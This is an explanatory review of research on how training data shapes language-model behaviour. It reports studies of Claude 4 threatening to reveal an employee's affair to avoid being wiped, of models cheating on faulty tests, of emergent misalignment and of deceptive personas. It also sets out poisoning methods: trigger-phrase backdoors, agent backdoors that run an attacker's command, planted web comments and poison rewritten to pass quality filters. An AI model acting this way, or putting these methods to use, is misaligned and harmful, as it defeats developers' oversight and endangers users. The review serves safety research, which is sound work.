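Later training can undo much of the benefit of filtering. The researchers fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers had judged safe. The cleanest model's rate of unsafe images rose by 8.7 points to 25.3%, about the same as that of the model with 5% contamination before fine-tuning. Rates for the contaminated models in the same size range rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points, so the gap between the cleanest and most contaminated models narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9. Fine-tuning may have made the models' images more realistic, and so easier to recognise as unsafe, but the researchers did not test this.

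### Harmful shares in language models

Fine-tuning experiments show a similar dependence in text. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, replacing some of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Kaplan then tested the model with and without written reasoning before its answers. The table gives the percentage of new medical questions that the model answered harmfully.

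| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 25 | 0 |
| 75% | 42 | 2 |
| 90% | 51 | 4 |
| 100% | 54 | 7 |

The change also spread beyond medicine. With reasoning off, the model became 5 percentage points less likely to turn down resources or influence its task did not require when 25% of the data was harmful, and 43 points less likely when all of it was. With reasoning on, this effect was undetectable up to a 75% harmful share, so a safety test run only with reasoning on would have missed a substantial change in the model.

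The true rates of harmful advice are probably higher, because the classifier recognised only 77% of the harmful answers in a sample from the original dataset. Every training set had 6,000 examples, so the number and share of harmful answers rose together, and the results can't separate their effects on the model.

There is no single percentage of harmful data at which harm begins. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy and safety both fell sharply when only 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. An experiment with posts from the forum 4chan suggests that the lowest share of toxic text is not always best for the finished model.

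### 250 documents

Data poisoning means deliberately inserting training examples to change how a model behaves. Attackers usually want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Researchers had generally described the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training corpus. On that view, an attacker would need more poisoned documents to change a larger model, because larger models train on more text.

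In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each standard run used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish to the training data, and repeated each setup with three random seeds. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

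They counted the attack as successful if perplexity, which is low for predictable text and very high for gibberish, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required a constant share of the training data, it would have taken about 5,400 documents to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

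In a second experiment, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. Poisoned examples made up 0.1% to 5% of the data in different runs, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many of them the model had trained on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

These behaviours are simple, and neither is dangerous in itself. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviours would persist after realistic post-training, or whether training in more complex behaviours takes more documents. The largest model in the study is small by current standards.

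### Why both findings hold

Since a prompt helps determine which part of the data a model imitates, the documents that matter most for a prompt with a trigger are the ones that contain the same trigger. If d of these are poisoned and c are clean, then

poisoned share among documents with the trigger = d / (d + c)

When the trigger is so rare that no clean document contains it, 100% of the documents that contain it are poisoned, whether the corpus has ten million documents or ten billion. Adding more clean text without the trigger doesn't change this, because none of it gives the model an example of other text following the trigger.

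Now suppose the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one clean document per million. In a corpus of 100 million documents, 100 clean documents contain the phrase, so adding 250 poisoned ones makes 71% of the documents with the phrase poisoned. In a corpus of 10 billion, 10,000 clean documents contain it, and the poisoned share falls to 2.4%. Harmful text is diluted even more when it promotes a general tendency, such as rudeness, because almost every ordinary document is an example of text that isn't rude. To keep the same influence on such a tendency, the amount of harmful text has to grow with the corpus.

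This account treats the model as a perfect imitator, so it doesn't explain why 250 documents worked and 100 did not. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate training updates on poisoned examples. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial mathematical explanation based on a model with one artificial neuron. If the neuron can't learn new features, the trigger's strength must grow in proportion to the inverse square root of the poison share. If it can, the inverse fourth root is enough. When the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must therefore be 100 times as strong without feature learning, but only 10 times as strong with it. Real networks learn features, which helps explain why tiny shares can work, but the result doesn't prove that the number of documents needed stays constant.

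A model's overall quality, by contrast, does depend on the share of its training data that is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly fit Δ = Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The researchers used larger fractions than the backdoor studies because they were measuring a general decline in quality.

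Fine-tuning experiments support the idea that competition matters. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The clean examples included refusals of harmful requests, but none contained the trigger.

A trigger can also be as broad as a subject. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure computer code and harmless conversations, then asked them unrelated questions under standing instructions that suggested a programming task. GPT-4o gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when insecure code was 20% of the mix, and 25.0% of the time when it was 90%. For GPT-4.1 the rate rose more, from 31.2% to 43.3%. The small change in GPT-4o makes sense if the harmless conversations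 contained little code, because most of the code in the mix would then have been insecure even at the 20% share.

The same reasoning should apply to rare material that nobody planted to attack a model, such as the scam links that sometimes appear in generated code.

### Comments planted on web pages

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a public web page would get into training data. Of about 182,000 pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced comments in stored copies of such pages. Plain-text extraction kept 71.9% of the replacements, and the cleaning rules used for Olmo 3 kept 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus.

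The estimate comes from a simulation, and the team posted nothing on live websites. It may be too high because some sites block automated posting in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal. It also applies to only one cleaning pipeline, and companies' private pipelines may remove more or fewer comments.

The team also planted text favouring one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Without planted text, the largest model preferred the chosen company in 52.5% of comparisons. This rose to 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of its training tokens, 71.2% at 0.01% and 71.5% at 0.1%.

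At the lowest of these shares, the shift was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The largest model had trained on 20 times as much text, so the same share meant 20 times as many planted tokens. This is consistent with the shift depending on the number of planted tokens, although larger models may also learn more from each example.

Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the effect. In the largest model, the remaining shift was 2 to 3 points, which could be noise because the test used only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies.

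### Backdoors in agents

Post-training protects less reliably against some other behaviours. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make the agent run an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied three stages of clean post-training.

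The team compared two triggers, a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it and an ordinary kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request. They gave the agent 32 tries at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any try produced the command. For the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would mean about an 8% chance per try. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

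So a rarer trigger is not always stronger. The experiment doesn't show why the file path worked so much better, because both triggers were probably uncommon in the clean text and they differed in several ways.

The attack used far more than 250 documents. A 0.1% share is about 500,000 documents, judging by the 2,500 in the smallest test. In single runs with the rare trigger, cutting the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 reduced the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. Teaching a model a command that survives post-training apparently takes many more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish. However, the corpus stayed the same size, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, and these runs can't separate their effects.

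The success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. It is unclear whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger. The study also covers only one fixed command, and an attack that has to adapt to each computer may be harder to plant.

### Poison that passes quality selection

In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether selecting only high-quality data keeps poisoned examples out of fine-tuning. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones and used an automatic quality scorer to discard the lowest-rated part. This worked well when the poisoned examples were openly harmful. Discarding the bottom 10% of the mix removed 70 of them, and discarding 90% removed them all.

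The researchers then had a language model rewrite harmful examples so that they scored well for quality but still weakened safety training. Cutting 90% of the dataset left about 200 examples, including more than 90 of the 100 rewritten ones, so the poisoned share rose from 5% to roughly 46%.

Another model rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Across three fine-tuned models, the scores after the 90% cut were 3.30 to 4.01 with the rewritten poison and 1.65 to 1.73 without poison. For Llama 2, one of the three, the stricter selection increased the poison's effect, raising the score from 2.55 to 3.30. The study doesn't cover pretraining. The rewriting also relied on access to a model's internal calculations, although the same examples weakened other models too.

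Adding the 1,900 clean examples reduced the effect of the poison unevenly. The score for the rewritten poison fell from 3.58 to 2.55 in Llama 2, but only from 4.32 to 3.94 in Llama 3. For openly harmful examples, the score in Llama 3 hardly changed, going from 4.65 to 4.64. Li and colleagues had removed harmful material from the clean set, so it probably did little to train the models to refuse harmful requests. In Kaplan's experiment, each correct answer replaced a harmful answer to the same question, and the model's behaviour changed gradually as the proportion of correct answers changed. A developer who wants to offset harmful examples may therefore need to add good answers to the same kinds of request, because harmless text on other subjects does little to counteract them.

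## How missing context changes what a model learns

A model can learn harmful things from text that any sensible classifier would label harmless, and the same passage can have quite different effects depending on what accompanies it. Counting harmful examples can miss this because it means judging each example on its own.

A page can lack safety context without its author meaning any harm, as with the drain thread. A locksmith's blog post about opening a front door without a key might not mention checking that the customer lives there, because readers in the trade would take that for granted. A model can then learn about the check only from other documents.

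### Facts that no document states

Deleting a dangerous statement achieves little if a model can infer it from the statements that remain. Early evidence on whether models can do this was mixed. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) fine-tuned a model on invented facts that each gave a name followed by a description. When given a description and asked for the name, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random one.

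*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that models can sometimes infer facts that their training data never states. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and a place labelled only "City 50337". The model could then identify the place as Paris and answer questions about its food, although no training example named it. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed mathematical function could sometimes compute its inverse. The models often failed, especially smaller ones on complicated problems. The researchers were interested in censorship because removing every statement of a dangerous fact from training data may leave enough hints for a model to recover it.

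### MedSafetyWorld

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in MedSafetyWorld, an artificial medical world where they controlled every sentence. It has 10,000 invented compounds, such as carvoraidon, and 1,500 outcomes, some safe (enhanced decision accuracy) and some unsafe (acute appetite loss). A program linked single compounds to outcomes 20,000 times and pairs of compounds to outcomes 6,000 times, mostly at random. It then turned the links into text using a large stock of sentence templates.

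A forward statement goes from a compound to its outcome, and a reverse statement goes from an outcome to a compound that causes it. Only one of the four combinations counts as harmful.

| Direction | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: what does this compound do? | Allowed | Allowed, because patients need to know about side effects |
| Reverse: what causes this outcome? | Allowed | Harmful, because it tells someone how to cause the outcome |

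The team pretrained a model with 135 million parameters from scratch on each of five versions of this text, using about 2.5 billion tokens each time. It then post-trained every model to answer the allowed questions and refuse the harmful ones. All five refused the harmful questions when asked directly, so the team tried two ways around the refusals. In a prefilled attack, the attacker writes the first word of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The team tried both the word "The" and a tag reading "Safe", and reported whichever worked better. In the second attack, the team fine-tuned the model on 5,000 harmless examples and then asked the harmful questions again. An attack counted as successful only if the answer named a correct compound.

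The baseline version kept all four kinds of statement. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for the other four.

| Version | Change to the pretraining text | Prefilled attack | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Harmful statements removed | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Rewriting | Harmful statements reworded to call the outcome dangerous | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| Stricter filtering | Every statement with an unsafe outcome removed | Near 0 | Near 0 |
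| Safety reflection | As in filtering, with short safety verdicts inserted throughout | 7.6 | 2.2 |

The model still answered 30.6% of the prefilled questions correctly (153 of 500) after every harmful statement was removed. Luck can't explain this, because about 13 single compounds cause each outcome on average, so a compound picked at random would be right about 0.13% of the time.

Li, Tang and colleagues conclude that the model generalised from safe statements. Suppose a filter keeps the statement that vorprilidon leads to diminished mental clarity but removes the reverse statement, that diminished mental clarity can be traced to vorprilidon. For safe outcomes, the text still includes both statements, such as "bendrexexil leads to enhanced sensory integration" and "enhanced sensory integration can be traced to bendrexexil". From thousands of such pairs, the model can learn that whenever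 X leads to Y, Y can be traced to X. It can then apply this rule to the vorprilidon statement and give the harmful answer when asked what would diminish someone's mental clarity. A model could similarly reverse a real leaflet's warning that two medicines together can stop a patient's breathing.

The experiment doesn't prove that the model used this rule. The model may instead have learned the link from sentences in the training text that mentioned a compound and its outcome together without saying that one caused the other. Either way, the link came from statements that the filter had no reason to remove. The success of the reversal seems to conflict with *The Reversal Curse*, but the conditions were very different. MedSafetyWorld's models saw each link in hundreds of wordings and had plenty of practice at reversing safe ones. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) likewise reports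 that standard language-model designs can learn reversal when their inputs represent whole concepts, although they usually fail on ordinary text.

Rewriting did worse than deletion. A rewritten sentence includes a warning that the outcome is dangerous, but presumably it still links that outcome to the compound, so the model is trained directly on the harmful answer. These rewrites used fixed templates, and more careful ones might leave out the dangerous detail or explain the danger better.

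Stricter filtering brought both attack rates close to zero by removing the facts that a model could reverse, but it also cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. Text that mentions no unsafe outcomes contains no warnings about side effects and fewer examples of how compounds and outcomes relate.

The safety-reflection version, a method the team also tried on real web text, kept accuracy at 75.0%. Its verdicts worked well only when they were in the pretraining text. When the team added them only in post-training, the stronger prefilled attack succeeded 44.2% of the time.

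The fine-tuning figures are harder to interpret than the prefilling ones because two appendices describe the 5,000 harmless examples differently. One describes them as safe questions that go from outcome to compound, and the other as questions about what pairs of compounds do. Questions of the first kind would have given the model extra practice in the direction the attack relies on, so a different kind of "harmless" fine-tuning might have done less damage.

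### Insecure code with and without a reason

Besides recovering a missing fact, as in MedSafetyWorld, a model may draw a conclusion about how it should behave. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on programming tasks in which the assistant's code contained security flaws that the users had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* recounts how the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

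Two comparison datasets helped show what caused the broad misalignment. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, the assistant gave the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for insecure code explains the assistant's answer without any need to assume bad intentions.

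The suggestion resembles a calculation of odds. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the assistant in its training examples is malicious rather than careful. After n similar examples, the odds become

new odds = old odds × (m / c)^n

where m is the chance that a malicious assistant would give the answer in the example and c is the chance that a careful one would. If nobody asked for flaws, m might be 50% and c might be 5%, so each example multiplies the odds by ten. Three examples take them to 1,000 to 99, or 91% malicious. If the user asked for flawed code, both kinds of assistant would supply it, the ratio is about 1, and the odds stay where they started. Nobody has shown that training performs this calculation, but it illustrates how a sentence in the request could change the lesson of an identical answer.

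The stated purpose did not protect every model in every setting. *Conditional misalignment* repeated the educational version with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the questions were worded like the training requests, with a mention of preparing class materials, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4.1 had apparently learned to behave badly in conversations that resembled its training requests.

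Models can also learn to give misaligned answers only on certain topics, even when the training data never states that condition. The same team fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and the harmful content was not limited to recipes. The training recipes never explained why the fish dishes were poisonous, so the topic was the only cue the model could learn from.

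Researchers disagree about what changes inside these models. One popular account is that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. The change probably involves more than a loss of safety training, because *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports much the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse.

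Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a fine-tuned model's bad behaviour depends on how closely a question resembles the fine-tuning data, and doesn't reflect a wholesale change of character. They measured this similarity using the original model's internal activity and found that more similar questions later drew more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a question's distance from the data and the malice of the answers was −0.73. Recasting the same content in a different format, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code, cut misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. A test that doesn't resemble the training data may therefore miss the bad behaviour.

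### Inoculation prompting

If a reason in the user's request can limit what a model learns, a developer could try adding one on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began each training example with a short instruction that asked for the unwanted behaviour, then removed the instruction for testing.

In one simple experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the researchers used the same answers but began every example with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish but with normal capitalisation.

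The team then used the method against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment in three settings, including insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow task. The instruction had to describe the behaviour; a similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors did not help.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In a simple version of this, the next-token loss pushes up the score of a token with probability p in proportion to 1 − p. If a Spanish word starts with a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If the instruction has already raised that probability to 0.90, the push is only 0.10. The model can produce the training answer by following the instruction, so it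 needs to change less.

Another experiment supports the idea that the instruction works through what a model already associates with it. After the team taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The result was weaker for Alice, whom the model had learned to associate with capitals.

With inoculation, as with the educational requests, the bad behaviour can return in the right context. *Conditional misalignment* inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. Telling the finished model "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers, although the same sentence had no such effect on the original model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives more of the suppressed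 behaviour when the internal activity it produces is closer to that produced by the training instruction. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similar wording did, so a developer can't find all the risky prompts by looking for similar phrases.

The source of the training answers also matters. *Conditional misalignment* describes a test in which GPT-4.1 was trained to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation instruction attached. When that instruction was repeated later, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the false training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

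### From small experiments to web pretraining

MedSafetyWorld does involve pretraining, but with a tiny model and a world with only one subject. It shows that removing harmful statements can fail even when the filter makes no mistakes. It can't show how often this happens with real web text, where a model would need more than one reversal to reach many dangerous facts. Real corpora also contain many explanations of why things are dangerous, and a model may connect these to demonstrations that lack them. Some evidence suggests that models combine documents in this way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that other training data confirmed than from sources that other training data contradicted.

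The evidence on emergent misalignment comes from training existing chat models on concentrated sets of question-and-answer examples. Web pages are more varied and rarely written in an assistant's voice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated whether such pages could have the same effect. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated internal features linked to misalignment. Many were opinionated blog posts, descriptions of fictional villains or accounts of people controlling others.

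The team turned these documents into answers by adding questions and cleaning up the text, then fine-tuned three models on the resulting pairs. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of answers were incoherent. When a language model instead used the documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, the rate reached 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. New pairs inspired by random web pages reached 4.0% with the same model and training setting, so the documents' subject matter contributed to the misalignment, but its effect depended on how the material was presented.

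Human writing can sometimes produce the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers from an online chemistry forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted ones caused more. Because even the upvoted answers caused some, part of the misalignment may come from fine-tuning weakening earlier safety training. Forum answers also come in the question-and-answer form that Vetter and colleagues had to add to their documents.

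It is also uncertain whether explanations in one set of documents can change what a model learns from later examples. Jose and Stastny (2026) studied this in *Shallow Beliefs* using reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model programming problems with faulty tests and rewarded it for passing the tests. The model learned to cheat and became broadly misaligned. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. Another team's replication found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the setup.

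Jose and Stastny then moved the explanation from the prompt into about 56,000 artificial documents and trained the model on them before the programming stage. The documents presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. After this training, the model's answers endorsed this view, even when challenged. But once the model had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models given no explanation. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the existing link between cheating and bad behaviour.

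O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had partial success with a related approach. They invented a new token to mark a quarantine setting and gave a 120-billion-parameter base model documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave in that setting for research purposes. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the token in the prompt. When tested without the token, the model gave misaligned answers in 17% of broad tests, compared with 41% for a model that had the same prompts but not the documents. The benefit did not hold reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well.

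Other changes to pretraining text have not prevented emergent misalignment either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose pretraining data differed in how it portrayed AI, and harmful fine-tuning made all four broadly misaligned. None of these experiments measures how ordinary web pages with missing explanations affect a model during pretraining. Vetter and colleagues note that this could be tested directly by adding the documents they found to the pretraining or midtraining data, or removing them, and comparing the results, but they did not have the computing budget to do so.

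## How writing about AI shapes the way AI models behave

Some of the web's text about dangerous behaviour is about AI. Novels and films feature murderous computers, newspapers report on chatbots that lied to their testers, and safety researchers describe in detail how a future system might deceive its developers or seize power. A model that is told it is an AI may act like the AIs in these descriptions. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what an AI's developers and users intend.

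Warnings about AI are ambiguous training text because they have to describe the behaviour they warn against. An essay on how an AI might hide its aims helps the people who test AI systems, but it can also train a model to predict what such an AI would do. Expressing disapproval may not help much, since "AI systems will probably deceive us, and that would be terrible" is still a prediction that AI systems will deceive people.

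*Alignment Pretraining*, the 2026 study that tested the hypothesis most directly, defines the alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a particular character. A simple way to picture it is

P(misaligned | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(misaligned | character)

Suppose the prompt "You are an AI" makes a model write as a scheming machine 30% of the time and as a helpful assistant the rest of the time. If the schemer chooses the misaligned action 90% of the time and the assistant chooses it 10% of the time, the model chooses it 34% of the time overall. Training on more stories about schemers could raise the 30%, and training on more stories about trustworthy AIs could lower it. Real models may not keep their characters this separate.

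### Resemblances to published predictions

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, notes that much of the misbehaviour seen in AI models closely matches what people had predicted online. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives Turner's three possible explanations: the predictions were correct, researchers look only for what they expect to find, or the predictions helped cause the misbehaviour.

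One case supports the third explanation. During the training of Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because published transcripts from that research had entered the training data. Anthropic took extra steps to remove the behaviour. Turner nevertheless told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was "pretty hypothetical".

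### Four versions of the training data

For *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and midtrained on about 50 billion.

- The unfiltered model used ordinary web text.
- The filtered model used the same text without most pages about AI or about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. A blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeats of other pages filled the gap.
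- The third model used the unfiltered text plus artificial documents in which an AI takes a misaligned action. These made up about 1% of its training data.
- The fourth used the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of documents in which an AI takes the aligned action, often after considering the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and must choose between making it loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts, and 1,503 from a textbook on AI safety. The artificial documents were based on the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. None were based on the textbook questions.

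The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-trained models had the instruction "You are an AI assistant."

| Training data | Base model, articles | Base model, textbook | Post-trained, articles | Post-trained, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Extra misaligned examples | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Extra aligned examples | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

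Among the base models, adding examples of AI behaving well worked far better than removing text about AI. The blocklist removed neutral pages about AI as well as negative ones, so the filtering result doesn't show that portrayals of AI as a villain caused the unsafe behavior.

The unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% that random guessing would produce. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, whatever it had learned about AI. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias toward one answer position. Some of its apparent misalignment may therefore come from difficulty with the test format, which would exaggerate the gap between it and the other models.

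### After post-training

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, but the extra aligned examples still had an effect. Under a stronger instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", the model trained on those examples made misaligned choices on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

The results for the model trained on extra misaligned examples are harder to explain. It started out as the worst of the four on the article questions, but after post-training it did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model's misalignment had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still training on misaligned documents.

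The benefit also depended on timing. When the researchers added misaligned documents only during midtraining, or in a short final stage after it, the base models made misaligned choices on 67% and 74% of the article questions, respectively. After post-training, the rates were 47% and 48%, worse than the unfiltered model's 41%. Because the researchers trained each version only once, the surprising improvement is a weak reason to add misaligned text on purpose.

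Good examples worked well even when added in the final stage of training. About 500 million tokens of them brought the post-trained rate on article questions to 14%, close to the 12% from eleven times as much text spread throughout training.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) found stronger evidence for starting early. The researchers inserted short first-person comments, written to follow a set of principles, into about 10% of pretraining documents. A model with 3 billion parameters chose fewer risky actions in unfamiliar moral dilemmas if the comments appeared throughout pretraining, but not if they appeared only at the end. The gap between the two was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 in a smaller model trained on less text. Late training may be enough when the test resembles the added documents, as the article questions did, but the two studies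 differ in too many ways to be sure.

The aligned examples modestly lowered the average score on seven capability tests, from 49% to 45% when they appeared throughout training and to 47% when they appeared only late in training. Most of the larger drop came from two reasoning tests, where scores fell by 11 points each. The researchers did not repeat the training runs, so they could not tell how much of these drops was due to chance.

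### What the questions measure

Choosing option A over option B is much easier than carrying out a deception, and it may not predict what a model would do with access to someone's email. The researchers say that their results measure tendencies and that their models were too small for realistic tests of action.

The artificial documents also closely resembled the test. The textbook questions provide some check on this, but the same model wrote them in the same format about similar risks. Other evidence suggests that the resemblance mattered. Adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than adding documents based on test scenarios. The scenario-based documents also had little effect on most measures of general personality.

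The benefit looks even smaller when compared with the results of another model. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which was trained without these added documents, made misaligned choices on 14% of the article questions and 10% of the textbook ones, almost as low as the rates for the model with extra aligned examples. Olmo 3 was more capable and had more extensive training, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents would improve a well-trained model.

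### Tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers reused the artificial documents to train a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three versions of the model: one midtrained on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, one on the same amount of misaligned documents, and one on neither. All three then learned to reason by working on mathematics and programming problems, with no safety training.

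On the original two-option questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller and they made far fewer misaligned choices. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversation, models trained on either kind of document were at least as well aligned as the untreated model, and on one test the misaligned documents helped more. Average scores on agent tests did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document might make misalignment more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently later. The researchers caution that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

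In Anthropic's blackmail test, an AI agent learns that an employee who is about to wipe it is having an affair. Claude 4 often threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. The paper argues that the model, in an unfamiliar situation, fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely learned from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

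In one experiment, models' rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and stories about AIs that behave well, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, Anthropic said publicly that it thought the misbehaviour came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

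The experiments don't establish that science fiction caused the blackmail, because nobody retrained Claude without it to see whether the blackmail stopped. Kutasov and colleagues also nearly eliminated misbehaviour in a set of related tests by training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant advised people facing ethical dilemmas. A remedy can evidently work without reversing the cause, so the success of the good stories is only indirect evidence that the bad ones caused the blackmail.

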